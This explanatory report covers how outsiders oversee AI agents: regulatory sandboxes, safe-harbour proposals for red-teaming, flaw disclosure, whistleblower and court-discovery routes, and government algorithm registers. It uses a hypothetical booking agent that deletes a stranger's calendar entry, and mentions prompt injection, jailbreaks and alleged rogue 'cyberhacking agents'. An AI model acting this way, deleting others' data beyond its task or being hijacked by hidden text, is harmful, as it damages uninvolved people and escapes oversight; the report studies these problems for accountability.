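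The authority must also send an annual report to the AI Office and to a board of national regulators. The report covers incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the law. The authority must publish at least an abstract of it online.

The public can read the exit report only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the board of national regulators need the firm's consent to see it, so a firm whose test went badly could keep the details from them too. The draft partly addressed this by letting an authority publish key findings that weren't confidential, and by treating information as open to disclosure unless the plan had marked it confidential.

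### Whose consent a real-world test needs

The AI Act also allows firms to test high-risk systems on real people outside any sandbox. Article 60 requires a testing plan, and Article 61 requires the test subjects' informed consent. The firm must first tell them the test's purpose, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause and their rights, including the right to withdraw. The 2024 text of Article 60 also requires that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in some other regulated products, such as cars and aircraft.

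The consent rules in Article 61 of the AI Act apply to tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the firm must agree on safeguards for people's rights, health and safety. The sandbox plan must also include an Article 60 testing plan where one applies, so the consent rules may cover high-risk systems tested there. A booking agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't clearly require anyone's consent to test it.

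Ben would have trouble relying on the consent rules even if they did apply, because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test. Ana participates when she asks the agent for a hall, but Ben only has a booking on the date she wants. A careful authority could make the builder warn everyone who hires the ten halls and give them a number to call, but the Act leaves that to the authority's judgment.

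### One sandbox in 27 countries

Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved it to 2 August 2027.

Few countries would have met the earlier date. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. There was still only one in operation in May 2026, according to the Regulatory Review, though others may have opened since. Germany's network regulator, its federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse have rehearsed for a sandbox with a pilot (ZEVEDI, 2026).

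The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT Agent. If it does, it must give smaller companies priority.

Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that firms may pick the least strict sandbox. The November regulation sets common selection criteria and templates to prevent this. These should help, but understaffed authorities will still need people who can read an agent's logs.

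On 4 December the member states also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, including temporary exemptions from particular laws (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles aren't binding, but Divissenko (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026) sees the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If experimental exemptions lead to permanent changes in the law, the public has a stronger reason to see their results.

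### Britain, Norway and the United States

American schemes rely more on waivers, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports setting up more of them, IAPP notes.

| Scheme | What the firm can get | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Guidance, supervised tests, protection from fines | Annual reports; exit reports if the firm and authority agree |
| UK financial sandbox | Guidance, limited permission to serve real customers, some waivers | Names of participants and general lessons |
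| Norwegian data protection sandbox | Legal advice | A final report on each project |
| Utah, since 2024 | Temporary agreements that soften penalties or waive state rules | Annual report to a legislative committee |
| Texas, since January 2026 | Up to 36 months without certain licences and rules | Annual report to the legislature |
| SANDBOX Act, proposed in Congress | Two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in all | Reports to Congress on the waivers |

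Participants in Texas's sandbox must send the state quarterly reports that include consumer feedback, and the state can't waive the core prohibitions in its AI law, such as the ban on building AI to encourage self-harm. The federal bill, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would put the White House's science office in charge of its sandbox. A company could appeal to that office if the agency responsible for a rule refused to waive it. This would speed up decisions but let political appointees overrule the agency staff who know why the rule exists.

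The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that AI featured in 37% of applications to the British regulator's innovation services, up from 31% in 2025. Of the proposed products, 64% had a retail element, so many of them could affect ordinary customers.

### What the funding studies measured

The best evidence that sandboxes work comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to evaluate whether a sandbox helps firms raise money. Firms entered the FCA's sandbox at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in funding between firms that had entered and firms that hadn't.

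Firms raised 15% more capital after they entered a sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, for example from 20% to about 30%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The FCA chooses its participants and may have picked firms that were about to do well. The staggered entry dates reduce this problem, because the FCA also chose the firms that entered later, but they don't remove it if the timing of entry was related to a firm's prospects.

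All of these outcomes are gains to firms, and they don't measure whether customers lost money or whether the sandbox stopped a harmful product. Investors might have paid more for a firm because the FCA had made its product safer, or because they took its admission to the sandbox as an official endorsement. The funding figures would look the same either way. To measure public protection, researchers would need to compare complaints and losses from sandbox products with those from similar products outside, and count the products that regulators made firms change or abandon.

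Sandboxes may also be unfair to firms that weren't admitted. Hellmann and colleagues found evidence of positive spillovers in the wider industry, which makes it less likely that participants gained only at their rivals' expense. But those spillovers, like the participants' gains, are benefits to business.

### What Norway publishes

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run an AI sandbox since 2021. Its final reports are the best model for public reporting on a sandbox. They set out the product, the legal question, the arguments and the authority's view in language that non-lawyers can mostly follow.

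In one project, NAV, the national welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave so that it could avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The report concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using such predictions to support its staff, but that its legal basis for training the model on past claimants' records was doubtful. Another report, on a university's trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, warned that the assistant could bring up any document an employee could open, including documents the employee should not have had access to. The same risk arises with any agent given broad access to an office's files.

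Datatilsynet also involved affected people in at least one project. The company Secure Practice wanted to profile employees to predict who would fall for fraudulent emails, and the project included focus groups with employees and trade union representatives.

These reports mostly analyse the law. They contain few measurements of how often a system went wrong, and they don't usually cover what happened to people once it was in use. For example, a reader could learn whether the booking agent may lawfully read Ben's name, but probably not how often the agent deletes his entry.

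### Sandboxes that have tested agents

The best-documented sandbox for agents so far was in Singapore, where three government agencies and Google tested agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. It began in August 2025 and lasted about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026).

The agents had three jobs. They found the faults that testers had planted on government websites, such as inactive pages and filler text. They tested chatbots for safety in several languages, which saved a lot of manual work but produced some errors. They also guided people through complicated applications for social assistance, where a mistake could cause someone to lose a benefit.

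The partners identified risks including weak human oversight, leaks of personal data and prompt injection. They recommended advance approval for higher-risk actions. For lower-risk ones, they would accept a later review if the action can be reversed and people can seek redress. An agent that deletes a calendar entry should at least have to notify Ben, even though the deletion might look low-risk by that standard because the hall can restore the entry. He can't seek redress for a deletion he doesn't know about.

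Singapore's sandbox provides useful evidence about how agents behave, but weaker evidence about oversight. Google, which sells agents, helped run it. The Cyber Security Agency called the website test successful in its summary but gave no error rate, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the agents were.

Other regulators have followed. In August 2026 Hong Kong chose 36 uses of agents for a financial sandbox with 30 institutions and 27 technology partners, Cheng (2026) reported in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*. In Britain, firms spent 20 weeks in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which supplies computing power and data, and some tested how agents handle failures and unusual cases, according to NayaOne's blog post *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase*. NayaOne has an interest in the scheme's success.

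In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement allowing an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions for real patients without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Those reviews could catch a common fault but would probably miss one that occurs once in 1,000 renewals.

### Who is in the room

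A sandbox gives a regulator some of what an overseer needs: information the firm volunteers, time for staff to understand it, and the power to stop the test. The public gets much less, and the people a product affects may not be represented.

Article 58 lists others who could take part in a European sandbox, such as certification bodies, standards organisations, researchers and other businesses, but it doesn't mention groups that represent affected people. The November regulation says authorities should involve civil society organisations "where appropriate". An applicant can appeal a rejection, but the scheme gives the hirers of the ten village halls no similar right to object if the authority admits the builder.

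Regulators may also grow too close to participants. An official who has spent six months helping a firm succeed may find it hard to fine the same firm two years later. The AI Act adds to this pressure by directing authorities to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation". The November regulation also lets an authority count a contribution to competitiveness when it weighs the public interest in an application. These aims are legitimate for industrial policy, but they conflict with the independence an overseer needs.

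Participants may also gain a reputation they haven't earned. Critics cited by the Regulatory Review argue that sandboxes can create a façade of legitimacy without dealing with wider risks. Aveni, which tested its service for checking AI agents in the FCA's scheme, writes in its marketing that "the Sandbox proved the assurance approach". That may be true, but a potential customer can't tell from that sentence what the test was or what would have counted as failure. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the test and its result whenever a firm advertises its participation.

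### What regulators can learn only by watching

Defenders' strongest reply is that a regulator learns things in a sandbox that it could not learn from documents. If the builder never considered what its agent does when a date is taken, no system card or audit report will mention that case. An official watching the agent at a real hall will see the deletion and can ask why the agent had permission to make it.

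Regulators have used the lessons from sandboxes. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems and helped the country's AI authority publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, according to Marcelin. The FCA is testing its proposed rules for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency) with a group of firms that plan to issue them, before finalising the rules. Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots as its programme's first subject, and in 2025 the state passed a law that protects everyone who uses such chatbots in Utah by limiting how the chatbots use their data and advertise to them.

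This is good evidence that sandboxes can improve rules, but weaker evidence that they protect people from a particular product, because a test is small and the firm knows that officials are watching. A test in ten village halls might produce 300 bookings in a few months, too few to reveal a rare fault. After the test, the firm can sell the agent to thousands of customers who give it different permissions.

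Secrecy causes much of the remaining trouble, and regulators could fix that fairly easily by requiring firms, as a condition of entry, to let every exit report be published after a delay, with trade secrets removed. Some firms would stay away, and regulators would learn nothing from them. Norway's experience suggests that enough firms would still apply, though its sandbox deals with legal questions, which are less embarrassing to publish than test failures.

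A publication rule would not affect firms that never apply to a sandbox. A developer that suspects its agent deletes strangers' bookings has little reason to show the agent to an official. In Europe, it can sell an ordinary booking agent without entering a sandbox, and the first outsider to test the agent may be someone like Ben.

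## Scrutiny without the company's permission

Outsiders can start investigating an agent without the company's agreement, even if the company stays out of every sandbox, but the company can often make it hard for them to finish.

| Route | What it can show | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a public product | That a fault exists, and how to reproduce it | Terms of service, account bans, legal threats, cost |
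| Collecting users' records | What the agent did in real use | Too few volunteers, privacy limits, blocked software |
| Journalism | Who was harmed, and what insiders say | Silent sources, threats of legal action |
| Leaks | What the company knew | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Early dismissal, delay, sealed records, settlement |

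Users' records are the nearest substitute for the logs companies withhold. Ana could give her agent's log to a researcher, and similar logs from forty users would reveal a pattern. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and companies can block the software that collects volunteers' data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the advertisements volunteers saw.

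Ben has no log to give anyone. In the EU he could use data protection law to ask the events firm for a copy of any personal data it holds about him, but he would first have to suspect the firm. The copy might include the agent's record of his name.

Journalists can find people who would never file a formal complaint and uncover incidents a company has kept quiet, as Reuters did with the hijacked German website. But they can't force a company to hand over its files, and readers often have to trust sources they can't identify.

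### Testing a product that anyone can buy

A researcher with an ordinary paid account could test the booking agent on a fake calendar without asking its builder. Independent testers have already found serious faults this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples such as safeguards that failed in less widely used languages, and ways to train the safeguards out of a model through the developer's paid service.

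#### Terms of service and account bans

The companies' terms often forbid such tests. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that the rules differed widely and were often vague. OpenAI, for example, barred national security uses without its approval, but the team found no direct way to request it. They conclude that the terms would prohibit research on how to breach a model's safeguards. They did not interview researchers, and their study does not show how often companies enforce the terms.

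Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator copied existing works. Each new account cost money, and the company also blocked Southen's credit cards and email addresses. Much of the paper's other evidence also comes from the team's own experience. The team says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and acknowledges that the paper's sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start such research.

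Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of the banned users were presumably not researchers, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were. About one appeal in ten succeeded, so some bans are mistaken, and a ban halfway through a study could ruin it.

#### Computer-misuse and copyright law

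Two laws also put American researchers at legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

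In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and "security" may not cover a test for bias or for deleted bookings. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rule, but the Copyright Office refused to recommend one in 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own services. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which the lawyer Harley Geiger said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for reform, which suggests that advocates had few to offer. Researchers are probably much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

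#### Cost and other people's property

If each test booking costs a dollar, the 30,000 runs needed to find a one-in-10,000 fault would cost $30,000, which few volunteers could pay. Testing only calendar conflicts could reduce the cost to about $300.

Tests of an agent can also harm people outside the company. If a researcher used a real hall's calendar to test whether the agent deletes bookings, Ben might lose his again. A fake calendar avoids this, but it costs more to build and may behave differently from the real one.

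### A promise not to punish researchers

Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose that companies offer researchers a safe harbour made up of two promises. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research that follows its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised access and waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical promise, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process and reinstatement after a mistaken ban.

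In return, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

Companies worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, so someone who stole data or caused damage would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a company can wait for the facts before it sues. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut that person off, and a later review can't undo the damage.

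The paper therefore suggests that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help a professor, but an artist with no institution might have nobody to vouch for him. An independent appeals process would help him, though more slowly, so companies should probably offer both.

Brundage and colleagues also want protection against lawsuits and suspensions, without blanket immunity. They point out that companies can make these promises without waiting for a law. But no company can waive criminal law, or consent on behalf of the owner of a website that its agent visits.

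#### What the companies offer

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In March 2026 it began rewarding reports of harmful behaviour by its agents (OpenAI, 2026). Reports of hidden text hijacking an agent qualify only if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions qualify if they show "plausible and material harm". A tester could report an agent that deleted bookings, but OpenAI would judge whether the harm was material.

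In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for faults in its code and infrastructure, if it decides "in our sole determination" that they acted in good faith. It asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until it gives written permission, and sets no deadline for giving it.

| Company | What its programme covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, some model safety research and harmful actions by agents | Excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), except in private programmes |
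| Anthropic | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Excludes model behaviour, which people can report by email |
| Google | Security flaws, including three of its four categories of prompt attack | Sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere |
| Meta, as of 2024 | Security research | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a model promise that any AI developer can adopt. It covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, and exempts good-faith researchers from terms that would hinder their work. It applies only to the adopting company's own systems, so it would protect a researcher from the agent's builder but not from the village hall.

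### Whom to tell about a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, software researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. This is harder with AI because many products use the same model. At the 2024 workshop Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model affected its developer and every company that built on it.

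*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), written by many of the same researchers, proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a shared system for passing reports on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) then introduced a reporting form. Before building it, the researchers surveyed 12 existing systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One system asked for 53 pieces of information and another for seven. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

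The FLARE-AI form has six required questions and further ones that depend on the answers. A researcher can save the report privately or send it to several developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. If forty builders used the model behind the booking agent, a researcher could warn many of them with one report. The service doesn't store reports centrally because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The form can't make a company respond, and although the researchers behind the form tried early versions with security experts, they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

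### Europe's right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets European researchers demand data from some companies. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data. To get internal data, they must first become "vetted researchers".

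Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need it to study risks to society or the measures against them, and that they will publish their results free of charge.

Researchers apply through an online portal that opened in October 2025. They can file with the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

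One group of researchers applied for data on the day the portal opened and was rejected on 19 February 2026. In *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), its members report that they failed on five of seven counts, including independence, data security and their reasons for wanting the data. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May and none had obtained data, though a Commission official told Brandstätter that the process was improving. The older route to public data has problems too. The Weizenbaum Institute describes inconsistent forms, platforms that stalled and poor-quality data.

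Article 40 of the Digital Services Act probably does little for the study of AI agents. *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, a 2025 article, lists X, TikTok and Google Search among the designated services, but no stand-alone chatbot. Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Act covers language models. Anthropic files reports under the Act for certain features of its Claude app, so parts of a chatbot can fall under it, but the duty to share data applies only to designated services.

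Researchers may have more success with a chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok in X, because they can ask about the platform's risks. If the Commission designated ChatGPT's search feature, researchers could ask how it selects its answers. A booking agent that changes entries on other people's websites is neither a platform nor a search engine, so nobody could use Article 40 to get its logs.

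### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a fault that outsiders could spend months looking for. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that also cover AI companies. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

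| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to act |
| New York labour law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or public body |
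| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or public body |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The employer, a public authority and, in some cases, the public |
| US federal bill, not passed | AI workers | A security weakness, a breach of law or a serious public danger | The employer, the Justice Department or Congress |

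California's definition leaves out an engineer who finds a danger while doing other work. That engineer can still use the state's general law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Neither California law lists outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell. An employee who took a concern to METR, the evaluator at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed, therefore couldn't count on these laws for protection. The EU protects disclosure to the public, and so to the press, if official channels have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Its AI Office accepts anonymous tips, but European law offers little protection to an engineer who loses a job in San Francisco.

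Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would give workers who suffer retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. By June 2026 the Senate had only sent it to a committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Employees may also have signed agreements not to speak. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes how restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deter current and former staff from speaking out. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

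Someone who knows that an agent deletes strangers' bookings would have trouble getting protection under most of these laws, because the fault isn't a catastrophe and may not be illegal. If they told a journalist anyway, the story might help Ben, but they might lose their job.

### Evidence under court order

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. A judge can order a company to comply and penalise it for refusing, which gives a claimant a power that invited evaluators lack.

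Discovery has already opened some of OpenAI's records. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give The New York Times and other claimants 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite the company's objection that this would invade its users' privacy. In Elon Musk's separate lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about the complaints he had made to the board before it dismissed Sam Altman, and his testimony became public almost two years after the dismissal.

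#### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI created rogue models, which one complaint calls "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

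OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep improving them, although no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI also said it was reviewing the rogue models, which it calls "misaligned models," and had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident.

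The most useful allegation for oversight is that OpenAI misled the public into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately. To prove this, the states would need to compare the company's public statements with its internal test results. The cases could therefore reveal evidence about agents, even though most of the complaints concern conversations with a chatbot.

#### The attempt to stop new models

On 12 November Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the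 chief executives' own warnings. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The groups say that they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers. They need to show such a loss because California's law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. A judge may well hesitate to halt an entire industry on that basis. But if the case survives the early motions, the groups could request the companies' records on attacks by their agents, even if they never win the order they want.

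#### What may stay sealed

Lawsuits are slow. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children, and the company settled with nearly every state in August 2026, for $18 billion. If Meta had been selling AI agents throughout that time, they would have gone through many versions. Courts also let companies mark documents confidential, so the other side's lawyers may read evidence that they can't publish or share with other victims. A company can settle before a trial makes the evidence public.

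Ben accepted no terms, so he could go to court, whereas Ana probably accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration. But suing over one lost booking is impractical, so he would depend on a state attorney general receiving enough similar complaints to act.

A settlement can make evidence public. When American states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, they made the companies publish millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use. The states suing OpenAI could ask it to publish its safety tests and incident records, with users' names and working attacks removed.

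## When the government is the one using the agent

Ben would be in a stronger position if the local council owned the village hall and used its own agent to manage the bookings. He could ask the council why he had lost his date, request its records and complain to an ombudsman without suing.

### What citizens can demand

In many countries, public authorities must give reasons for decisions that affect someone's rights or benefits. Dutch and German law impose this duty generally, while in Britain it depends on the statute and the circumstances. People can also request an authority's records under freedom-of-information law. Citizens need these rights more than customers do because a customer who distrusts one shop's agent can use another shop, but a country usually has only one welfare agency.

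Governments buy much of their software, though, and a supplier that keeps its methods secret can undermine all of this. The school district in Houston, Texas, once judged its teachers partly by scores from a company that treated its formula as a trade secret. Teachers could lose their jobs over a score that neither they nor the district could check. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss anyone over unverifiable scores.

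A records request also fails if the authority never received the record. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that sent requests to 42 American agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about the algorithms they used, such as what data went into a decision.

Citizens who can't leave can still vote or write to their representative. But *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) points out that residents take their complaints to elected officials long after a system's designers have settled its priorities. An official who doesn't know those priorities can't defend or promise to change them.

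### What the registers list

A public register can tell people that an authority uses an algorithm before they have a reason to complain about it. Britain's register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for its departments in February 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 125 published records. The Dutch Algorithm Register is much larger. Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries in June, 40% more than eleven months earlier.

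| Register | Size | Who registers | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 125 records by April 2026 | Central government departments and public-facing agencies | Most police tools, most council tools, security secrets |
| Netherlands | 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026 | 513 organisations have joined, including many municipalities | Details that could harm investigations |
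| EU database | Few entries likely before December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems and public authorities that use them | Entries on policing, migration and border control |

The Dutch register includes municipalities, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the Dutch government uses more algorithms than the British one. Municipal coverage is also uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries in June, Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda hadn't joined. Nobody knows how many algorithms either government uses, so we can't tell from either count how many are missing. The British entries also range from tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending to a mortgage repayment calculator, according to the register's site, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*.

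The British rules cover tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives the example of software that schedules medical appointments by priority. An agent that decided who got the village hall would probably meet the same test. But the rules don't yet require councils to publish anything, so Ben's council could choose whether to do so.

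#### Police and security services

The largest gaps are in policing and security, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. British police forces did not have to file records and had filed only two, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request in 2024. The British rules also exclude bodies that are exempt from freedom-of-information law, and let departments withhold anything they could refuse to release under that law.

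The Dutch justice and asylum ministries identified 32 systems that they had to publish by the end of 2025. According to a government letter to the lower house of parliament, a ministry can in exceptional cases keep an internal record instead, for example to protect an investigation. Only the European Commission and national supervisors will be able to see the EU database's entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control.

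Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler could use a detailed description of a customs model to avoid a search. But this is a much weaker reason to hide that the model exists.

#### Empty fields

A register's usefulness also depends on the quality of its entries. The Dutch government's internal auditors examined 37 entries from ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported their findings in October. Officials had almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly. But the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, the field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros, and outsiders couldn't understand a third of the entries at all.

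Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and some were unsure whether the developer or the user should register them. Bought algorithms, which are the most likely to involve a supplier's secrets, are therefore also among the most likely to be missing from the register.

Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a general statement about their use of AI. A year after the requirement took effect, many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to a study described in ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

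Agents will make registers harder to keep up to date. The British policy sensibly exempts officials who use an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise internal meetings. If the office later connects the same assistant to its case files and lets it email applicants, the department should publish a record, but somebody has to notice the change first.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment makes an authority consider the harm a system could do before using it. Canada's is the best-known model. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. It covers the system's purpose and data, how seriously a decision could affect someone, and whether the department could reverse that decision. The department publishes the results.

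The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the possible points, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can reduce its risk score by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II and could decide cases without a human.

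This rewards departments for taking precautions, but each department answers the questions itself and has an interest in a low score. It must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. For an agent, any new tool or permission should count as such a change. The directive that requires the questionnaire excludes national security systems.

The EU will require public authorities to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. They will have to put a summary of each assessment in the EU database, except for uses that are not shown to the public there.

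### Conditions in the contract

Before signing a contract, a public body can refuse to buy a system that the supplier won't explain. Santoro therefore wants governments to set limits on what a system may do, and to require suppliers to show how the system stays within those limits before they win the contract.

Some governments already use this power. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems and let outsiders review them. Under the British register policy, authorities should warn bidders to expect publication. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that the government's digital spending controls now also require departments to comply with the register's rules. A department that ignores a transparency policy may take it more seriously when its budget depends on compliance.

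#### What suppliers say about themselves

Many American public bodies start by asking suppliers to describe their own products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, designed a form with 23 open questions for this purpose. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers for how much relevant information they contained, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

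Suppliers described their products' purpose fairly well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this, but 22 got the lowest score for training data. More than half of the forms (21) contained no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a performance measure but gave no number. Suppliers that did give results usually didn't explain the test, so a buyer could learn very little from a figure such as one supplier's "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

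The interviews suggest several reasons. Some suppliers treated the form as advertising, since the Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Suppliers also worried that competitors would get their answers through a freedom-of-information request, so a law meant to increase transparency can lead suppliers to write less down.

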